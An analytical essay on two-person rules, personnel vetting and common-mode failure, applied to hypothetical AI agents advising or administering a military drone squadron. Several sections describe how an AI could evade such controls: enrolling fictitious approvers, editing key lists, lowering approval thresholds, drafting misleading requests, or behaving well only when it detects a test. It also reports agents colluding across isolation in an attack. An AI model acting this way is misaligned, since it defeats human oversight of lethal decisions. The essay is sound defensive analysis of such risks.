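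Holders can also do damage by lying. If the person at *x* = 2 hands in 3 instead of 2, the first two shares give a secret of 6, and the drone will reject any order sealed with it. Adding the third holder's share would reveal the problem, because the three points no longer lie on one line. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) treats such blocking as a danger in its own right, requiring protection against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use".

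Secret sharing still exposes the whole secret to two machines. The dealer, which splits the secret into shares, has it from the start. The computer that combines the shares has it afterwards, and if that computer keeps a copy, it can act alone the next time. More elaborate schemes let the holders produce a valid tag together without assembling the secret key.

### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the secretary of defense, explains how this happened in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

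The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. A bomber was to carry twelve of them, six on a pylon under each wing. Before the flight, maintenance staff at Minot decided to swap one pylon for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan, but the documents crews used for daily work still listed the original pair. The missiles on one of those original pylons still had their warheads, and a missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead.

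Four groups should have discovered this. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check the status of every weapon inside before any other work began. The convoy crew had to check the payload before towing the pylon away, the crew chief before accepting it at the aircraft, and the aircrew before taking off. The breakout crew did its check improperly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure at all. The convoy crew at Barksdale followed it and found the warheads.

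Crews had been taking shortcuts for years. The opening check should have taken about 45 minutes, but breakout and convoy crews had begun working at the same time to save effort. On the day of the flight, they were hitching the trailer to the tow vehicle while the check was still under way. Placards and orange cones had once marked the pylons without warheads, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. Some people ordered to "verify" the payload did not think this meant looking at it, and inspectors had not noticed any of these changes.

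The crews did not carry out the checks that existed, and one other control was missing. The Air Force had once required each group taking custody of a weapon to confirm the serial numbers and sign a formal document. It still required this for intercontinental missile warheads but had dropped it for bomber weapons, on the grounds that they moved only on base. The Board recommended bringing the signatures back.

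Minot shows that the number of people checking can be a misleading measure of safety. If four independent checks each miss an error one time in ten, all four miss it once in 10,000. The four checks at Minot were not independent, because the crews probably all believed that the missiles were harmless. An outdated list had the same effect on the later crews as deliberate deception, though no spy was involved. The case also supports human checks, because a single crew that looked at the missiles discovered the mistake.

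### John Walker's keys

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist and, in Norfolk, a custodian of the Navy's cryptographic material. He sold that material to the Soviet Union for 18 years and made about $1 million, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). USNI News (2014) reports that he retired on a Navy pension in 1976. By recruiting a close friend, his brother and his son, he kept the sales going until his arrest in May 1985. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* states that the ring let the Soviet Union decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984.

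The encryption worked as designed, because whoever holds the key is meant to read the traffic. In 2005 Laura Heath, an Army major, studied one of the systems Walker betrayed, the broadcast that carried operational orders to ships at sea. In her abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2009) in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why that system was so defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". Part of her answer, quoted in *Masters thesis analysis of spy case (2005)*, is that far too many people had access to the keys. She also found that the Navy's auditing methods could not detect illicit copying even in theory.

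An auditor who counts key lists can notice a stolen list but not a copied one, because the copied list is still in the safe with its serial number intact. Under two-person integrity, a partner is present when somebody opens the safe and can see the copying as it happens. The missing control was therefore effective two-person custody of the keys. The reader on Schneier's blog remembered the Navy's two-person requirement as a consequence of Walker's arrest. This is only one man's recollection, but it fits Heath's description of a sailor who could copy the lists alone.

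Walker's case suggests that collusion is a realistic risk, since he recruited three people close to him to spy with him. But he used them to extend his access after he had left active duty, and a rule barring friends and relatives from serving as each other's second person would have made such a ring less useful. Heath also blames the division of responsibility for the system's security among many organisations, which let gaps develop. Separating duties therefore protects a system only if someone remains responsible for its security as a whole.

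### An AI as one of the two

Three roles for AI in the squadron put these rules to the test. All three are hypothetical.

Suppose the squadron replaces the intelligence officer with an AI agent that has its own account and approves or rejects each identification. The squadron could sensibly want this because the agent does not get tired, nobody can bribe it, and it could compare the video with thousands of past images.

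NIST defines *dual authorization* as requiring two authorised "persons", each able to detect a wrong procedure. The agent would fall outside that definition, but the key server might not enforce it. In the usual software version of the rule, the second approver can be any authorised user other than the first, and the server can only compare accounts. It would accept as two approvers a pair of agents running on the same model, or one person and an assistant program that clicks "approve" for an absent colleague.

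If an AI agent replaces one of two human approvers who both examine the video, a misaligned planning tool has to deceive one person and get past another program, instead of deceiving two people. If every squadron uses the same agent, someone who secretly alters the model gains one of the two approvals in every squadron at once, whereas a recruiter would have had to approach officers base by base.

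The squadron can keep most of the benefit by still requiring two people to approve an order and letting the agent block it and explain its objection, but not count as an approver. A faulty agent could then block good orders, which is a real drawback in a war, but it could not supply a missing approval for a bad one. It might still do some harm if the officers began to treat its lack of objection as proof that an order was sound.

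### An AI that drafts the request

In the next case, both approvers are human, and an AI writes the request they read. This looks like a textbook separation of duties because, as in the payroll example, one party prepares and another authorises. Both officers are present and have genuine cards, and neither can act alone.

A manager can catch fake employees on a payroll clerk's list because she has some idea of who works in the office. If she knew her staff only from the list, she would approve paychecks for people who did not exist. The two approvers have the same problem if everything they know about the vehicle comes from the request. The old work list at Minot, which no AI had written, misled people in much the same way.

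The formal rules would not reveal the problem. They require each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, and in this case the procedure is correct and authorised. The squadron would do better if the intelligence officer watched the unlabelled video and wrote down what he saw before opening the AI's draft, then compared the two. This takes longer, and he has to be good at reading video without help, but it gives the commander a second, independent account of the video rather than just a sign-off on the AI's draft.

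### An AI as key manager

The third role, administering the squadron's accounts and keys, is the least visible to the approvers. An AI in this role would enrol new officers, replace lost cards, reset PINs and schedule key changes. Much of this is dull work that software can do well, and an AI might notice an unused account that a busy administrator had forgotten.

An AI that manages credentials and approval settings could bypass a two-person rule without approving anything or holding a key share itself. It could issue a replacement card in the commander's name, register a fictitious officer, or lower the number of required approvals from two to one. The key server would still enforce its rule, but the AI would decide whose approvals count.

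Sealed hardware that releases a tag only after two signatures is meant to stop an AI from misusing a key directly, but it has the same weak point. The hardware needs a list of whose signatures to accept. If the AI can edit that list, it can generate two signing keys, enrol both and sign twice. Secret sharing also fails if the AI is the dealer, the party that splits the secret into shares, because it would know the secret no matter who received them.

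The old rules for people suggest how to limit an AI. The Air Force did not let the person at the gate form a two-person team with someone inside, so the software that admits approvers should not be able to supply an approval. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* quotes the principle that people who administer access should not also administer the audit. An AI that manages accounts should therefore have no control over the log of its own changes. Adding an approver should require two people outside the squadron, and a sealed device should generate the keys without showing them to the AI. The AI could still track expiry dates and suggest changes.

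The Pentagon's ban on combining knowledge of bypass methods with access to weapons is harder to apply to software than to people. A language model that helps engineers study weaknesses and also manages accounts would combine the two. An agency could use separate models with separate data, but it would have to know what data each was trained on.

American nuclear policy has begun to account for digital access. One of the four standards in the 2024 instruction covers unauthorised acts "by physical or digital means". The Department of Defense explained that it was relying more on digital technology as it replaced Cold War systems. But the instruction still defines "access" as close proximity to a weapon, which an AI on a server never has. The digital equivalent of a no-lone zone would be a list of commands that no single account, human or software, can carry out.

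### An AI that cannot turn a key

Defenders of these rules can answer that an AI cannot release a weapon alone if it holds no share and cannot turn a key. This reply is strong because it does not depend on the AI's honesty, on anyone's ability to test for hidden aims, or on how clever the next model will be. A person has to physically turn a missile key, and even a very intelligent person or AI cannot work out the rest of a secret from one share.

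A two-person rule also limits how a disaster could unfold. An AI that needs two people's consent can act only as fast as they do, and it has to persuade them again for every strike. It also leaves behind a request that investigators can read. Either person can refuse, even for a poor reason or on a vague suspicion.

The defenders' reply that an AI cannot carry out a release alone holds only if the shares stay with real people whom no software can add or replace. Otherwise, an AI that manages accounts may be acting alone when the records show two people. The reply also does not cover what those people believe when they use their shares. An AI that drafts the request does not need to act alone, because it has two people with genuine shares to act for it.

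A two-person rule would also require many reviewers in a fast campaign. Maven can reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations an hour. If all of them went forward and two people separately examined each target for five minutes, the cell would need about 167 people working at any moment. The Army's exercises with Maven used about 20. Commanders could strike fewer targets or find more analysts. If they instead cut each review to 30 seconds, about 17 people would be enough, and the records would still show two approvals for every strike.

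## Personnel reliability programmes and the vetting of AI systems

A two-person rule works only if at least one of the two people is honest and alert. The United States therefore screens people before they handle nuclear weapons or launch codes, and keeps checking them for as long as they do that work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in 2026 that the government should also vet AI models in sensitive posts. How well this could work depends on how much of the vetting relies on things only people have, such as debts, doctors and off-duty lives.

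### Who needs certification

The rules for people are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022. The Department of War's online list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed that version in July 2026.

The manual divides nuclear posts into two classes. People in critical positions have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, or can cause a launch directly or indirectly. They include missile crews, submarine commanders, and the staff who distribute sealed authenticators or prepare targeting material. People in controlled positions have access without technical knowledge, or guard the weapons. Examples are crane operators, armed guards, and the Air Force staff who issue keys and combinations. Clerks and cooks who never get near a weapon need no certification.

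"Technical knowledge" here means enough knowledge to tamper with a weapon, a critical component or launch-control material in a way that normal monitoring could miss. The critical class also includes people who could degrade a part of the command system whose failure might, almost by itself, disable the whole system. If the hypothetical drone squadron had nuclear weapons, a person who did the job of its targeting tool or ran its key server would probably hold a critical position.

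### Screening and continuing evaluation

A certifying official decides whether to certify someone, and must have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging them. The official reads the candidate's personnel file and the results of a background investigation, normally completed within the past five years. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. The official then interviews the candidate in person, separately from any routine briefing for newcomers. Some command-and-control posts also require random polygraph tests.

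The manual lists nine areas of concern: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. It also lists mitigating factors, so that debts from an unexpected medical emergency, for example, count for less than debts from gambling. A few findings, such as selling illegal drugs, disqualify a candidate automatically. Otherwise the official makes an "overall common sense judgment".

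After certification, the official must still observe his people frequently and take their off-duty behaviour into account. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. When the official has not seen a reservist for months, he can call the civilian employer, run a credit check or hold another interview.

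An official who doubts someone's reliability can suspend them at once without starting a formal removal. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. Permanent removal, called decertification, requires written reasons and a review by a more senior official. The head of the military service or agency can later reinstate the person, but only if the original problem no longer exists.

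The Department of Defense requires an annual count of decertifications, sorted by reason, but its manual contains only the blank form. An older official figure comes from *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The programme covered about 66,500 people in 1990, and for several years it had permanently removed less than 4% of them annually, or fewer than 2,700 people. The reasons ranged from drug use and serious crime to poor physical health, so the figure does not show how many people might have committed sabotage.

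Screening people only on entry is not enough. If 4% of a group lost certification each year, about 18% would lose it within five years (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). All of them would have passed the entry screening, and many would have stayed in their posts for years if nobody had checked them again before the next investigation.

### Warning signs that colleagues kept to themselves

Officials see only part of a person's life, so the programme relies on colleagues to report the rest. Colleagues often did not, and a Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem from peer reports.

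The letter describes two Navy cases. In one, a serviceman killed himself on guard duty. He had talked to colleagues about suicide and reincarnation, but they told nobody because he was always "joking around". In the other, a man's colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing someone. None of this reached the people responsible for his certification. He killed three people and then himself. The Navy concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

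Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who studied insider cases across many organisations, warned in 2014 against assuming that someone will read such signs correctly. The Navy cases fit their warning, because the information existed but stopped one step short of someone who could act on it. The rule at the time did not require colleagues to report each other. The current manual does, but a sailor may still be unwilling to inform on a friend.

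GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that reviews in 2014 found that frequent and intrusive inspections had left nuclear units more focused on preparing for inspections than on their people's reliability. The services have since simplified the programme. The Department of the Air Force revised its supplement to the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, to let certifying officials decide more efficiently.

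### Apollo's proposal

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) set out Apollo's argument in a policy memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They reduce insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, equipment, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

AI models already meet the first element. They run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may handle its most sensitive unclassified data. For the second, the memorandum cites tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and it also cites ordinary mistakes, such as accidentally disclosing secrets.

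Because the definition includes accidents, it is easy to satisfy. An image classifier that mislabels a bus can damage national security, so it qualifies as an insider risk even though it has no aims to investigate. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the London defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider more narrowly as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It notes that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Vetting is mainly useful against this narrower kind of insider, while a commander would learn more about the classifier from an accurate count of its errors.

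Apollo Research also claims that most American insider-risk policies leave out AI because they define an insider as a person. The web version of its memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, cites a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Pentagon instruction, which both refer to "a person", and the security rules for contractors, which refer to "personnel". Apollo acknowledges in the memorandum that some policies use broader wording.

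The Pentagon's list of manuals includes one from December 2024 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so the department does not treat such software as exempt from scrutiny. But passing these tests does not settle whether a trusted component still deserves its access, which is the question Graves raised. If a planning tool began to behave oddly in its second year, an office that deals only with "personnel" might not think it was responsible for the tool.

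Pistillo and colleagues make three main recommendations:

1. Test each model adversarially in the circumstances in which it will work, to find out whether it can misuse its access and tends to do so.
2. Monitor it continuously once it is in service, and report and block harmful actions promptly.
3. Add controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both the tests and the monitoring.

They also want the government to define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model, and to set procedures for containing it and revoking its access. The third recommendation matters most for weapons because it does not assume that vetting works. One control of this kind is to require approval from two people who have their own view of the target.

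### How alike human and AI insiders are

The memorandum calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. This is a fair description of the damage, since an agency that finds secret files on a public website has the same problem whether an analyst or an AI agent put them there.

It is a poor guide to prevention, though, because security officers need to know how an insider differs from everyone else and what might change its behaviour. The memorandum itself suggests that AI may be the greater danger for now, because agencies already have programmes for people. This is still a difference in risk, even if better policy could remove it.

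Officials certify missile officers one at a time, whereas evaluators who test an AI model learn something about every copy that runs with the same instructions and tools. Testing therefore takes far less effort per post, but any fault the evaluators miss will be in all of them.

Updates cause more trouble. A missile officer usually changes little from month to month, so the Pentagon can wait five years before investigating him again. But a supplier can replace the model inside the squadron's planning tool within months, and the new model inherits the old one's account and permissions without its track record. Changing the same model's instructions or tools could also alter what it does. Certification would therefore have to apply to a specific version in a specific setup and lapse when either changed.

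An AI also has no life history. Of the nine areas in the Pentagon's manual, money, drugs and alcohol have no counterpart in a model, and it has no medical records. Honesty, respect for rules, security violations and misuse of computer systems still apply. Vetters lose most of the evidence from life outside work, such as the finances that helped to catch Aldrich Ames.

RUSI adds that most AI systems have little ability to act on physical objects, so they would have to cause physical harm indirectly, for example through a power station's control system. This does limit the squadron's tools, which cannot pull the pin from a missile. Martin and Mercer expect this limit to ease as robots improve. They also think AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones, partly because nobody yet knows which early signs to look for. The prediction is reasonable, but they give no detection rates for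 either kind.

In other ways, an AI is easier to vet and remove than a person. An interviewer can ask a candidate about loyalty only once or twice, and the candidate remembers the first conversation. Evaluators can restart a model from the same point a thousand times, changing one detail each time, much as Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 attack. An agency can also log everything a model reads and writes at work, while officers would not accept such monitoring at home. It can withdraw a model without the hearings and pension disputes that can follow an officer's removal.

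Apollo assumes that human vetting works when it argues for borrowing from it. Its memorandum says that the government has "successfully" addressed threats from its own personnel and contractors, yet five of its six examples of human insiders had access to classified information through federal work. They include Robert Hanssen, Edward Snowden and Ana Montes, a Pentagon intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Martin and Mercer, by contrast, write that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. The insider cases make it risky to copy the procedures without checking which of them work, though they don't prove that screening is useless, because nobody can count the spies it deterred.

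### Army Cyber Command's agents

The US Army has begun to manage some AI agents like new staff. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, initially with nearly a dozen people, to build agents for its networks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force began with a handful of jobs, such as data engineer. By October it had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents.

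The command trains each agent and has it work in a sandbox, where people check the results and retrain it. Over time they let it work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where a human operator continues to check it before the pair moves on to another task. Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said his staff treat each agent "just like a human operator" and reduce the guardrails in steps as the agents learn.

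This is a sensible way to start, since a mistake in a sandbox does little harm and a narrow job limits the damage. An important difference from the nuclear programme is that Eubank's approach treats a good record as a reason to loosen the limits. In the nuclear programme, a good record does not reduce supervision, so a missile officer with 15 clean years still faces drug tests, reinvestigation and a two-person rule.

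Retraining also makes an agent's record harder to rely on. If the command retrains an agent after each task, the agent that receives wider permissions differs slightly from the one that earned them. It may be better, but someone would have to repeat the earlier checks to find out.

Eubank, who is in charge of the project, said that none of the agents had yet strayed, but he did not say how many tasks this covers. If an agent completed 1,000 sandbox tasks without straying, the command could be fairly confident that its true rate of straying was below 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But an agent that strayed at almost that rate and handled 1,000 tasks a day on the live network would stray nearly three times a day.

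### When a model knows it is a test

That calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would on the live network. The assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in service. The opposite error, in which a model behaves well in the test and badly in service, is worse for vetting.

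Apollo and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed someone was testing them. A developer can therefore make a model more test-aware without intending to, although one training run can't show that awareness always rises.

A test could still be useful at a recognition rate of 20.6%. Suppose the agent recognised 206 of its 1,000 sandbox tasks and always behaved well in them, whatever its real tendencies. The other 794 tasks would still be informative, and the highest plausible rate of straying would rise from 0.3% to just under 0.4%. If it recognised 95% of the tasks, only 50 would be informative, and that rate would rise to about 6%. The trend is therefore more worrying than the 2025 figure. Testers may also undercount recognition, because they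 often rely on a model's written reasoning and can miss cases it doesn't mention there.

Evidence from 2026, including OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, does not suggest that the problem has gone away. In May, Apollo Research warned that evaluation awareness can undermine security assessments and called for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. An agency that buys a model through a contractor may not get that access unless the contract requires it.

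Suspecting a test can make a model more careful or more reckless, and a commander can't assume which. A model that often suspects a test might behave well in real work too if it thinks that bad behaviour has consequences, just as random drug tests keep people sober on days when nobody tests them. But in the Mythos 5 case, the model often treated real people as simulated and carried on with its attack.

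Human inspections have a similar weakness, as the nuclear units that prepared for their inspectors showed. But colleagues and creditors see parts of people's lives outside the inspection. A model's nearest equivalent is its ordinary work. The squadron could give the planning tool complete records of old missions, mixed in with new ones in the same format, and compare its plans for the old missions with what experienced officers had decided. If the tool had not been trained on those records, it would have few clues that a mission was a test. The method would be much less useful for events the squadron has no records of, such as a political crisis in which a tool with a secret loyalty might finally act on that loyalty.

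### Who can take a model off duty

The nuclear programme makes one commander accountable for each person's fitness, and he needs no proof of wrongdoing to act. If the certifying official loses confidence in someone, he must decertify that person, subject to a more senior official's review. The same rule would suit the squadron's planning tool. The squadron's commander can't inspect the model's internals, and the supplier has a commercial interest in keeping it in use, but he can notice that three plans in a week left out the same kind of obstacle.

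He would first have to hear about it. The planners who use the tool every day are the closest thing it has to colleagues, and they might dismiss a strange plan as a glitch, much as the sailors dismissed their friend's talk of suicide as a joke. They need a simple way to report such a plan to someone outside the supplier, without being blamed if the explanation turns out to be harmless.

Suspending an AI system would also have to be practical. When an official suspends a missile officer, another certified officer takes the shift. But if nobody in a squadron has drawn up a route by hand for two years, the commander may keep using a planning tool he no longer trusts. The squadron would have to keep people in practice at planning without the tool.

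## Common-mode failure when one AI advises every check

Suppose copies of one AI model advise the intelligence officer, the squadron commander and the lawyer who reviews the strike. Three people check the order, but a single fault in the model can mislead all of them. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several checks fail at once.

Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had redundant hydraulic lines so that losing one would not matter. But all three lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident destroyed that part.

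### Shared data, shared models and shared messages

Separate checks on a strike can fail together if they rely on the same data. Suppose the officer and the commander use targeting tools from different companies, but both tools analyse the same drone video. If a tarpaulin hides a bus's windows, both tools may label the bus a rocket launcher, and a tool from a third company might do no better. Similarly, in the false alarm of 1979, several command centres displayed the same exercise data.

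The officer and the commander can also share a model. It might interpret drone video for the officer and a radar image for the commander. If its training has left it prone to label long vehicles on hillsides as launchers, it may make that mistake with both. A flaw that somebody planted in the model would also be present at both checks.

Finally, systems with different data and models can become less independent when they communicate. If the targeting tool writes "launcher, confirmed" in the mission file and another tool reads the file before examining its own image, the second opinion is partly a copy of the first. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because engineers often connect tools this way to make them more useful.

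Tools that share a model and a video can fail together because of either one, so switching one tool to a new supplier or a new camera removes only one of the two risks. Neither change helps much if the tools read each other's conclusions.

### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate failures from shared causes. A chapter of the textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, suggests the model for calculating how often such equipment fails when needed. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from an engineering software company, calls it the most basic model of its type. The model assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

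Let *q* be the probability that one check passes an unsound order, and let β be the share of these failures that have a common cause. The common cause defeats all the checks with probability β*q*. Each check also fails by itself with probability (1 − β)*q*. Two checks therefore both fail with probability

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

Suppose each check passes 5% of unsound orders, so *q* = 0.05. The share that gets past every check is then:

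| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

If the checks are independent, adding a third cuts the risk to a twentieth of what it is with two. At β = 0.2, a third check barely reduces the risk, because the common cause alone lets through 1% of unsound orders however many people check them. Halving β to 0.1 would help the squadron more, bringing the risk with two checks down to 0.70%. At β = 1, even a second check doesn't reduce the risk.

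The squadron could estimate β by giving both checks 1,000 old orders it knows are unsound. Independent checks would both miss two or three of them, while checks with β = 0.2 would both miss about 12. But few squadrons have 1,000 orders they know are unsound, so most would have to be invented, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Even an accurate β would understate the risk from an adversary. The 1.16% figure averages over all unsound orders, as if they arrived at random. An enemy who learns which disguises fool the shared model can keep using one of them, and both checks will then fail nearly every time. If the model is commercial, the enemy may be able to study it at leisure. A misaligned planning tool would have an even easier task, because it drafts the orders and could wait for a case that the checks handle badly.

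### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, several versions run on the same input and a voter takes the majority answer. The method is as reliable as promised only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in January 1986.

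The experiment's programming task came from an aerospace company and resembles a decision in the command chain. The program reads radar reflections, determines whether they come from a threat, and if so signals the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

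Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed.

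Shared teaching doesn't explain this, since the common faults they had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of all faults affected two or more versions.

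One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. This can defeat two checks even if they share nothing. Suppose one vehicle in ten is hard to identify, and each check gets 1% of the easy vehicles and 41% of the hard ones wrong. Each check's average error rate is still 5%, but both checks fail in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69% of cases, nearly seven times the figure for independent checks. An enemy who always presents a hard vehicle gets past both checks about 17% of the time.

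They also suggest that compilers and testing remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, an AI model that has passed many tests may have few faults left, but rival models are more likely to share them.

The experiment covered only one task, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that the method never works. Its supporters criticised them, and they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the work.

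Engineers had also used two versions more cautiously, by having the system stop when they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed by too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This rule suits decisions about strikes better than a majority vote does, because waiting usually does less harm than bombing a bus. But it offers no protection when both programs give the same wrong answer.

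### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also make shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

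More recent models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 63. If their errors had been independent, and each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have been wrong together on one question in 32,768.

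Either approver in the squadron can refuse a strike, so the decision is not made by vote. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so letting one dissent stop a strike would have caught most of the shared errors. But 15 advisers, each with a veto, would also block many sound orders, and a commander who saw an objection every few minutes would soon look for a way to switch some of the advisers off.

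The effect of correlation on numbers can be startling. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as good as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one model alone. That gap is within the margin of error, so the other nine copies may have done no harm, but they did not visibly help.

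Using different models does not necessarily help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different forecasting models and estimated that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. At that correlation, the formula above gives only about 1.2 for three models and a maximum of 1.3 for any number of them.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Upgrades could therefore make each check more reliable but also make the checks more likely to fail together. If new models cut each check's failure rate from 5% to 3% but raised β from 0.2 to 0.5, two checks would both fail on 1.52% of unsound orders instead of 1.16%. These numbers are invented, and a large enough drop in the failure rate would outweigh the rise in β.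 But an agency that tests only one model at a time would see an improvement in either case.

These studies used exam questions, forecasts and legal problems, not targeting. Matching wrong answers also do not translate directly into a value of β, which depends as well on how often both models are wrong. Still, the results make β = 0 a poor default assumption. Anyone who claims that two AI-advised checks are independent should have to show it with measurements on the actual task.

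### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems that are meant to be separate can also start communicating while they are running. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

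These 700 agents shared information and divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to benefit the group. They had not each judged independently that the attack was a good idea. METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

The 1,200 agents that joined in were a small part of those OpenAI launched. METR warns that its data missed some of the activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The numbers are therefore approximate, but the transcripts and messages METR had leave little doubt that the isolation failed.

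Testing each of the squadron's tools in isolation can give a low β that no longer applies once the tools are in service. If the planning and targeting tools can leave notes for each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it was in the test. The squadron would have to check what the tools exchange, including ordinary mission files that nobody thinks of as a message channel. Its tools may have less reason to cooperate than OpenAI's agents, many of which had an impossible task and were trying to fool the same scoring system. But if a supplier trained several tools to get plans approved, those tools would also share an objective.

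### More guards and less care

Common-mode failure can make an extra check useless or even harmful. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that adding guards could make the plants less secure.

Sagan's example, in extracts reprinted by Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing (a figure chosen for simplicity), the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two, and about 1.2% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it put two engines on the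 777.

A third check never increases the risk in the beta-factor model, but it can in Sagan's. An AI reviewer that can only read a strike request and object to it is like an extra check in the beta-factor model. One that can also edit the shared mission file is more like an extra engine in Sagan's, because its errors can spread to everyone else who uses the file.

Sagan's other two mechanisms involve people. The first is shirking, where each person takes less care because others are checking too. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people took part in the reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed the mistake, but he offers no evidence that a smaller group would have done better.

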